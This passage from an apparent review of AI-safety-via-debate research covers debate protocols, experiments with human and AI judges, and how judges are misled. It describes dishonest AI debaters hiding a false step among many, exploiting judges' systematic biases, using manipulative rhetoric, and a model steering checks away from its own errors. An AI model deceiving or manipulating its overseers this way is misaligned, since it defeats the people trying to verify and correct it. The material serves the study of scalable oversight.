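Many steps depend on human judgment, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent this judgment as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it reaches its answers. The debaters rely on their own predictions of what people would say, and the judge asks real people only about the disputed step. Those people would therefore see the same small number of sentences however long the contract was.

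People don't always agree, so Alice gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose she is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. She estimates how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the flaw is there. Alice wins if the share who say it is comes close enough to 75%, and Bob wins otherwise. Each debater also supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine whether the study stays in or out for the rest of the argument, so neither debater can control the outcome alone.

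Alice could still reach a badly wrong conclusion by making an error at every step that is too small for the judge to notice. The theorem includes a number K, which limits how much these small errors can add up. If each human probability is off by at most ε, the probability of the final answer can be off by at most Kε. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with the square of K but not with the length of the argument.

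That number can still be impractical. When K is 1, the judge in the published protocol must collect about 20 million human answers to a single disputed question. The proof requires only that the number stay fixed as arguments get longer, so a practical version could presumably use far fewer.

The method also requires that the people behind the oracle be able, given enough time, to check the whole argument step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version people can check may be far too long for an AI to write, even if the AI's own reasoning is short. If the length grew as the cube of the number of AI steps, for instance, 10,000 steps of AI reasoning would become a trillion steps for people.

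The debaters must also predict human answers very accurately. The theorem allows people to disagree with one another, but it treats the share who say yes as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are wrong about some questions.

### Making the prover find the mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) return to splitting an argument during the debate, so that nobody has to write it all down. They first published the method in 2025. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only gives their probabilities and doesn't have to say which sub-claim is wrong. Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is too high or too low.

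Suppose Alice hides one false step among 1,000 by splitting her argument into ten parts, each part into ten smaller ones, and each of those into ten steps. Bob says exactly one of the ten parts is wrong and gives each a 90% chance of being right. Alice picks a part to pursue. Bob gives each of its ten smaller parts a 99% chance of being right, and in the last round he gives each step a 99.9% chance.

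Alice picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low. A person then judges the step. If it is right, which happens 999 times in 1,000, Alice gains 0.001. If it is wrong, she loses 0.999, so on average she gains nothing. She can also earn money in earlier rounds if Bob's new probabilities don't fit his previous ones, but here they do.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing code. A reviewer often can't find the bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Until the programmer provides enough tests, the reviewer can keep his estimates low, and a programmer who doesn't know where the bug is can't show that any estimate is unreasonable.

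Bob could give the same estimates if all 1,000 steps were right. An honest Alice would then gain 0.001 every time instead of nothing on average, a difference so small that it would barely affect training. The method therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong.

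If all ten parts of an argument have to be right, ρ is 10. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do is much more stable. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. To deny a claim like this, Bob has to put at least one supporting study's probability about 25 points too low, and Alice can catch him.

For an argument with d levels, the theorem makes two promises:

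- If Alice is honest, can answer every sub-question and has a stable way of splitting the claim, she earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob with a limited amount of extra computing power can hold her average earnings close to that sum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly.

If no stable way of splitting a true claim exists, Alice may lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method provides no way to distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. They suggest that debaters could use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where one wrong step invalidates the whole argument, and reserve this kind of debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

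The second promise holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on a particular one. Bob's strategy has to fit the one Alice has already chosen, and the proof's bound on the computation he needs grows eightfold with each extra sub-claim per round. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it, because the procedure it uses to build the strategy needs the true answers, which would take an impossible amount of computation to obtain. The original theorem also contained an error in its definition of stability, which three of the paper's current authors found and corrected in the July 2026 version.

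The method needs only one human answer per debate, in the last round, but it treats that answer as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list protection against systematic human errors among the improvements they would like to see.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

A later protocol removes some of these weaknesses. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let Bob object to an argument for being too fragile. Their debate works as follows:

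1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the result is above an agreed limit, ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, using weights that come from the same calculation.
4. They repeat this for d levels, and a person judges the last sub-claim.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob then has at least about a 26% chance of finding an error by checking one of the 66 at random. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice instead says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it. Bob might then have to check all 50, and the sensitivity is 50.

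Bob has to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers, but he doesn't have to know which ones are bad. At each level he has at least a 1/ρ chance of following a false sub-claim, so over d levels he catches a lie with a probability of at least $1/\rho^d$ per debate. The table applies this formula to the ledger and to a three-level argument in which each claim rests on 99 others.

| Argument | Sensitivity | Levels | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates for a 95% chance | Steps in the full argument |
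|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger, both halves must be right | 2 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 3,070 | 1,024 |
| 66 of 99 claims true at each level | 3.9 | 3 | 1 in 59 | about 174 | 970,299 |
| 50 of 99 claims true at each level | 50 | 3 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 | 970,299 |

Random picking is useless for the ledger, because reading every entry would take less work. The ten halvings work there only because Bob can add up the entries and see which half is wrong. But for an argument that rests on broad majorities, a couple of hundred debates can replace nearly a million checks, even if Bob doesn't know where the mistakes are.

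Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for every individual question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. An honest Alice must still be able to answer every sub-question she raises and find a way to split her claim that isn't too fragile.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. If even the best way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of its d levels, Bob and the judge together need a number of human answers proportional to $\rho^d$, including answers that Bob predicts for himself. Classical proof systems get around such limits by using the details of the program they check. Doing the same here would require knowing the "code" behind human judgment, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. Some weaker assumption about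 how people judge might still help.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses no opponent. Li and colleagues explain that its method works if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong, or if those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is a special case of low sensitivity, so an opponent may not always be necessary when an argument is robust. But this method requires everyone to know the full computation from the start, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice split her claim as she goes.

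Li and colleagues' protocol relies on people to accept the rule that connects the sub-claims to the conclusion, for example that a majority of papers is enough, and to judge the last sub-claim correctly. An isolated mistake does limited harm, because a liar who claims 66 papers needs at least 17 false ones, and Bob may pick any of them. But if people share a misconception that makes them accept all 17, Bob will never catch the liar, however many times they repeat the debate.

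## How able the judge has to be

Li and colleagues' judge has to get only one small step right, whereas in most experiments the judge reads a whole answer and the arguments about it before giving a verdict. If she faces only a capability gap, those arguments may contain nothing she can use.

Suppose the homeowner and two roofers look at the same photograph of her chimney. One roofer says the flashing is sound, and the other points to a corner where it has lifted. The second roofer helps her if she can see the lifted corner once he points it out but would have missed it on her own. If she can't tell lifted lead from a shadow, she can only choose which roofer to believe.

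### Judges who see everything

Kenton and colleagues found signs of all three cases. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and hid nothing from the judge in six of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strengths each served as judge. All of these models are much weaker than current ones.

Debate beat assigned consultancy on these six tasks, but the harder test is whether it beats the judge answering alone. On the five tasks that used only text, the result depended on the judge:

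- Gemma 7B, the weakest, did worse after a debate than alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better after a debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse after a debate.

Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments. Even when the debaters quoted from an article Gemma couldn't see, it did no better than it had alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. Kenton and colleagues regard the two judges of intermediate ability as the best guide to overseeing a stronger model, and those judges benefited little or not at all.

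A judge can also fail to use a useful argument. The researchers read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles. In 11 of these, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing the reading that suited its answer.

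Kenton and colleagues tested open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would give if asked directly and the other must oppose it. Judges caught the first debater's mistakes much more often than in open consultancy, but did slightly worse when it was right, because the opponent still had to argue against it. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the first debater was right 84% of the time, so judges' extra suspicion was misplaced on most of those questions. Overall, the strongest judge was about as accurate as in open consultancy, and weaker judges were less accurate.

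### Stronger debaters and wider gaps

To compare debaters, Kenton and colleagues gave them Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. In their version, a debater rated $E_A$ beats one rated $E_B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_B-E_A)/500}}$$

A debater with a 250-point rating lead wins about 76% of the time, and one with a 500-point lead wins 91%. When the researchers hid an article, debaters with higher ratings made judges somewhat more accurate. When they hid nothing, the debaters' ratings and the judges' accuracy both varied less. Judges may depend less on the debaters when they can read the question themselves.

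Elo ratings can also express how far an overseer lags behind the system it oversees. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses them this way. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, it covers four games: debate, the party game Mafia, backdoors in code, and wargames. At a given Elo gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

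The measure concerns nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Smaller steps narrow the gap between each overseer and the model it oversees, but every step has to work. If each of three steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three work only 73% of the time.

These results measure how often oversight succeeds, not how much the debaters' help adds. A judge may gain little from hearing the debaters if it is nearly as able as they are and would often succeed without them, or if it is so far below them that it often fails even with their help.

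### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines when debate helps a weaker judge, using newer models and a different kind of opponent. A proposer writes a solution to a problem. A critic reads it, decides whether it is right, and gives reasons. The two then exchange two rounds of replies, and the weaker judge labels the solution right or wrong. The critic can agree with the proposer, so it doesn't have to attack good answers as the opponent in open debate does. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

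The researchers used 976 problems from programming contests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. Hidden tests and solutions determined which answers were correct. In five pairings, a stronger model acted as both proposer and critic for a weaker judge.

| Task | Proposer and critic (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points |
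|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero, although the experiment could have missed gains of less than about three to five points.

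Macro-F1 is a score that penalises a judge for giving the same verdict every time. It starts from the F1 score for a single label:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

For the label "wrong", TP is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, FP the number of right answers it rejects, and FN the number of wrong answers it accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong". If 60 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts all of them is 60% accurate. But its F1 is 0.75 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

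The Gemini pairing shows how a critic can change the verdicts. The proposer solved 75 of the 120 puzzles, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Verdicts of Gemini 3 Flash | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 74 | 75 |
| Right answers rejected | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 22 | 10 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 23 | 35 |

With a critic, the judge accepted 12 fewer wrong answers and rejected no right ones. Its accuracy rose from 81% to 92%, and its macro-F1 from 0.77 to 0.91. The critic objected to 35 of the 45 wrong answers and to only one of the 75 right ones, and the judge overruled that objection. A critic who objected to every answer would have given the judge no way to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

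Invented objections were rare on the puzzles, where a false rule has to fit several examples at once. On code, critics objected to a right answer in 3% to 11% of all cases, usually by tracing the program incorrectly. A false trace can look convincing to a judge who isn't running the program.

Part of the improvement comes from the critic undoing harm done by the proposer's explanation. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it wrongly accepted 16% of all cases and wrongly rejected 21%. The proposer's explanation made both right and wrong answers more convincing, so wrong rejections fell to 2.5% but wrong acceptances rose to 27.7%. With a critic, wrong acceptances fell to 18.5% and wrong rejections stayed low.

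### Two conditions

The paper proposes two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer. It isn't enough for the critic to find checking easier than solving, because every model in the experiment did, including those in the two pairings where debate brought no gain. In those pairings, the critic classified answers about as well as the judge did alone, so the judge had little to learn from it.

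Second, the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. In one programming problem, the program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only sums below n. With three nodes, the program would therefore try to build a tree for a sum of 4, although the minimum is 5. The Qwen3.5-35B judge worked out the minimum for itself, wrote a new test case and rejected the program, which it had accepted when judging without the critic.

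In another problem, the gpt-oss judge was given the critic's equally good objection that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote a table in which the program handled zero as a special case, which the program did not do, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Another model, Claude Opus, classified how the judges had reached their correct verdicts. In the three pairings with gains, the judges did some of their own checking for 78% to 100% of these verdicts. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Qwen3-4B also checked less with a critic. Nobody compared these classifications with a human reader's, so gpt-oss's large drop is more reliable than the exact figures.

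The researchers then kept the transcripts from the first Qwen pairing and replaced the judge with the stronger 122B model. Macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.83 in debate, so the gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3. Because only the judge changed, this is better evidence for the first condition than a comparison between model families.

There is less evidence for the second condition. Because they tested only five pairings, the researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis. Neither condition was met in the two pairings that showed no gain, so the comparison can't show which condition matters, or whether both reflect how capable the models are.

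The replies after the critic's opening had no measurable effect. In the three pairings with gains, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. On code, the first Qwen pairing cost about 2 cents per problem with a single critique and 6 cents with a full debate. The researchers also tried two independent consultants instead of one, still without a critic. This did not significantly help the Qwen3.5-35B judge and made Qwen3-4B less accurate, so the first pairing's gain from debate didn't come simply from using the stronger model more. These tests looked only at verdicts, so the replies might still be useful in training.

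### The mathematics results

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later forum version of the same work, added competition mathematics. With these problems included, debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject. But consultancy is a poor baseline here, because on mathematics the judge always did better when it saw only the answer than with consultancy.

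| Macro-F1 on mathematics | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by six points, but showing the judge only the answer, without the proposer's defence or a critic, could work just as well. Only the strongest pairing did better with a critic than with the answer alone, and the weakest did worse with a full debate than with no argument.

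One commenter objected that macro-F1 favours a judge who accepts and rejects about equally often, even if it is guessing. Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges would score if they accepted answers as often as the real ones. On code with the first Qwen pairing, debate gained about one point with random judges and 14 with the real ones. In plain accuracy, the five significant gains ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 points, so they were smaller than in macro-F1 but not an artefact of that metric.

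The same commenter said that a critic who is allowed to agree is more like a grading aid than a debate opponent. The authors accept that their format isn't adversarial. Their results therefore support asking for an independent critique, but provide little evidence about whether rivals rewarded for winning would reveal the truth.

It is also unclear how much of the judges' success came from checking. Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected because the questions a critic gets wrong tend to be harder. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges mostly approved whatever the critic said, even though the paper reports high rates of checking. A judge may go through the steps of a check and still reach the critic's conclusion. Following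 the critic does little harm when the critic is trying to be right, but it offers no protection against a critic who is trying to deceive the judge, and none of these experiments used such a critic.

### When a little checking makes things worse

A judge who can check only a few claims may do worse than one who checks nothing. Suppose the homeowner hears ten statements from a roofer. If he is honest, all ten are true, and if he is lying, nine are. She checks one at random and finds it is true. If she first thought there was a 50% chance he was honest, she should now raise it only to about 53%, because nine of a liar's ten statements would also have passed. If she instead takes one confirmed fact as a sign that his whole case is sound, the check has misled her. A liar can encourage this mistake by filling his case with true but irrelevant statements.

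Checks can also make an honest party look dishonest. Suppose the roofer says that the last owner replaced the flashing "without any trouble". The records confirm the work but don't mention whether there was trouble, so a strict check fails the statement. If one true statement in ten fails for reasons like this, a judge who treats any failure as proof of a lie will wrongly conclude that an honest roofer lied in one check out of ten.

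Extra evidence does no harm on average to a judge who weighs it correctly. The risk of harm is greatest for a judge who can carry out a check but can't tell how much the check proves. That risk should shrink as she becomes able to check the claims that decide the question.

In some experiments, weak judges made mistakes when they tried to check the answer themselves. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the main prompt told the judge to work through an example itself and to distrust the proposer's defence. In some debates, the proposer and critic both correctly said that the program worked, but the judge rejected it because of a bug it had made up. In one case, it claimed that a line of code would overwrite the end of a list, although the previous line prevented that. Removing these instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy but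 hardly changed it in debate, so debate's gain over consultancy for that pairing fell to 7.3 points.

The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, perhaps partly because the judge then made more formatting errors, so shorter instructions aren't always better. But Kenton and colleagues also found that asking judges to reason step by step before answering made no difference or made them worse. They suspect that weak judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning in the transcript. The second condition is therefore demanding, since a judge who checks badly may do worse than one who simply trusts a good critic.

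### Finding the actual error

A judge can reject a bad answer without knowing what is wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tests these two abilities separately. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. Language models had to say whether a solution, or in some sets a single sentence, was flawed, and then identify the error. A Claude model decided whether their description of the error matched the expert's.

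| Material | Best model identifies the error | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam solutions | 80% | 34%, one clinician |
| Graduate-level science solutions | 69% | 79%, a model that was also shown the correct solution |
| Faulty reviews of computer programs | 77% | 60%, human experts |
| Reviews with the right verdict but faulty reasons | 40% | 26%, human experts |

On the science problems, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but worse at saying where the error was. The three would have looked like similar judges in an experiment that recorded only verdicts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are probably out of date, but the difference between detecting an error and locating it still matters when choosing a judge.

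The low human scores partly reflect how often experts describe the same error differently, and the clinician's score comes from one person. Recchia and colleagues wrote or prompted many of the errors themselves, and a model trained to deceive might make different kinds of errors.

The last row of the table most closely matches what a judge faces when a critic objects. In these cases, the reviewer correctly said whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons, and both the models and the experts often missed the faults. A judge who rewarded critics only for correct verdicts would have given all of these reviewers the full reward.

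## What misleads judges, and whether panels help

A judge can overlook a fault because her attention slips or because she overlooks every fault of that kind. A slip is a random error, which she or someone else would probably catch on a second reading. An error she makes every time is systematic, and rereading doesn't correct it. A liar can plan to exploit only systematic errors, because he can't predict random ones. For example, if he knows that a judge takes technical language as a sign of competence, he can use it whenever he has something to hide.

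Khan and colleagues examined the 161 wrong verdicts of their human judges. Inattention contributed to 11 wrong verdicts in consultancy and 25 in debate. In 14 consultancies, the judge went along with the consultant without plausible evidence. In 26 debates, the right answer was hard to show with quotations, which would have been a problem for any judge.

### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose the homeowner shows the photograph of her chimney to five neighbours and accepts the majority's view. Each neighbour is right 60% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three of them are right is

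$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

With 25 neighbours the majority is right 85% of the time, and with 101 it is right 98%. But if the neighbours all make the same mistakes, they always vote together, and the majority is right 60% of the time however many she asks.

Most panels fall in between. Suppose that in one photograph in five, a shadow makes intact flashing look lifted. Each neighbour judges these photographs correctly 20% of the time and the others 70% of the time, which still averages 60%. A majority vote of five neighbours is right about 84% of the time on ordinary photographs and 6% on those with a shadow. Its overall accuracy is 68%, the same as for independent neighbours.

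On photographs with a shadow, the panel does worse than a single neighbour, and adding more neighbours makes it worse still. This weakness doesn't show up in the average, but it is serious because a roofer who can choose which photograph to show will choose one with a shadow.

A judge who knows when she can't tell is much harder to exploit. Michael and colleagues argue that debate should be useful without settling every question, as long as judges avoid being "exploitably confidently wrong". If the neighbours answered "not sure" whenever they saw a shadow, the homeowner would get fewer definite answers, but the roofer would gain nothing.

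### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether debaters can win votes with manipulative rhetoric. Two AI debaters read the same detective story. One accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a puzzle website had most often thought guilty. Each debater spoke three times, to set out facts, argue and rebut. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without reading the story.

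The researchers used four stories and 68 debates. Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side used one of four techniques: speaking at greater length, using professional-sounding jargon, committing logical fallacies, or exploiting anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. That side accused the culprit in half of these debates and the innocent suspect in the other half.

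| Technique | Shift towards the side using it (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All four combined | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |
| Greater length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

The combined effect is statistically significant, but no single technique's effect is, because fewer people judged each one. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so some of those judges may have responded to that reason rather than the length.

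A shift of this size can make lying the better strategy in a debate. Suppose a judge would normally side with the honest debater 55% of the time. If only the liar uses these techniques, that falls to about 46%, so the liar wins more often than not. If both debaters use them equally well, the effects may cancel out, but then the honest debater also has to manipulate the judge.

The 8.6 points don't measure the effect of typical rhetoric, because the researchers screened the debates. Six AI models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version.

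The opponent also had no chance to respond to the manipulation, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and kept the other side's from the ordinary debate. The experiment shows that a judge who reads both sides can still fall for these techniques, but not whether an opponent could prevent it by pointing out the fallacies and explaining the jargon.

Speaking order may matter more than any of the four techniques. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the order was fixed within each of the four stories, so part of this difference may be because some stories were easier than others.

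The 88 participants who correctly named the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants named the side after giving their verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it manipulative. The gap therefore doesn't show that warning judges would protect them. Participants who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who explained their verdicts. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that direct judges to the evidence, but they haven't tested any.

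### What the judge already believes

A liar can rely on a false belief the judge already holds instead of creating one. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Carro and colleagues tested on ten topics whether debate can overcome this bias. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general belief, along with specific claims that fit one or the other. For example, someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft is more likely to accept that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic travel in the 1970s. About half the judges started with the false belief.

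The 507 human judgments came from five experiments with roughly 100 people each. Four used debates, and in two of those the judges then discussed their verdicts.

| What the human judges read | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0 | 63.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5 | 54.3 |
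| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Only the first improvement is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. It is also the largest of the four, and that group had the lowest starting score. Still, accuracy rose in all four groups that read a debate, by an average of about 10 points, and fell slightly in consultancy. That average is probably a better estimate of the effect than the 16 points of the main result.

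The second row is from a test of whether a debate changes what people believe about the subject or only their answer to one question. The judges' final accuracy in that test was similar to that in the first row, but not significantly better than guessing.

Consultancy made judges more confident without making them more accurate, which is the problem Michael and colleagues worry about. After a debate, judges' confidence was a useful sign of whether they were right. In the pooled results, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 74% when they reported at least 75% confidence.

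Most people were unfamiliar with these subjects, so their prior beliefs were probably weak. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covers COVID-19 and climate change, on which people tend to have firmer views. According to Carro and colleagues, human judges improved less in that study. Resistance to debate among people with strong beliefs could explain this, but those judges also started with higher accuracy and so had less room to improve.

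### Research that confirms the first answer

A judge who knows which answer an AI gave may treat that answer as her starting belief. Recchia and colleagues examined this in a second, longer experiment, in which 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions were of the same kind as in the first experiment. Participants stated their confidence, then saw an answer from GPT-4. They knew that GPT-4 was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They stated their confidence again, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate.

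Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those participants were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, which is not a significant difference. Copying GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%, so about 20 minutes of research per question did not make participants more accurate than copying.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even on the questions it had got wrong. They often reasoned that the answer was probably right because they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding nothing can justify slightly more confidence. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose a wrong answer one time in five, a search that finds nothing raises the chance to 79%. But when a search does expose a wrong answer, confidence in that answer should fall to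 zero. A judge who weighed her findings correctly would therefore become less confident in wrong answers on average, whereas these participants became more confident.

The research questions may have failed because they came from the model under examination. Experts reviewed the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, or 55% of those it marked as high priority. A model with an incentive to hide its mistakes, which GPT-4 did not have here, could presumably suggest less revealing questions.

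The experiment had no opponent, and Recchia and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about debate. An opponent might find the contradiction that participants missed. But the result suggests that judges shouldn't learn a trusted model's answer before they hear the arguments.

### More persuasive than experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in text chats. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. AI systems moved them about 13 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

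The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying how it argued. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

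These results bear most directly on consultancy, where a judge alone with an AI faces a more persuasive party than any human expert in the study. They also suggest that a human opponent would be outmatched unless the rules limited how much and how fast the AI could write. Even under such limits, the AI moved opinions about as far as the coached debaters did, so the limits don't protect the judge from persuasion.

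The results are much weaker evidence about judges who hear both sides, because nobody argued against the persuader. The policy questions also had no answer key, so the study can't show whether people moved towards the truth. When two copies of the same AI debate, neither is generally more persuasive. The outcome then depends on whether the true side is easier to argue, as Khan and colleagues found when debaters could quote from a story hidden from the judge.

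Unequal advocates are a greater danger. *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, from Legal Futures, reports on tests of 20 AI systems acting as legal judges. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the most uneven contests. If advocates took each side equally often, a judge who decided purely on the merits would side with the stronger one half the time.

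### When the judge is a weaker AI

Carro and colleagues' results with human judges did not carry over to AI judges. The same debates helped one of the judges in the table, significantly harmed another and made no significant difference to the rest.

| AI judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
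| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Elasky and colleagues would predict that debaters can help only if they know more than the judge. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to gain. Gemma had more to gain but ended up no better than chance. Two other small models also became less accurate, though not significantly.

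The researchers also gave the AI judges prior beliefs through their instructions. Among judges told to hold the false belief, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they change their minds, because the instructions were both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

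Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI judges with assigned personas outperformed both human judges and AI judges without personas. Carro and colleagues suggest that their own instructions may have overridden more of what the models knew than Rahman and colleagues' did. Both studies imposed beliefs on the models, so neither shows how a model would handle a misconception it had picked up in training.

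### The case for a jury

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that a diverse jury, whose members have different weaknesses, might reduce the danger. Recursive debates are particularly vulnerable to this because the debaters' choices determine which small claim the judge has to decide.

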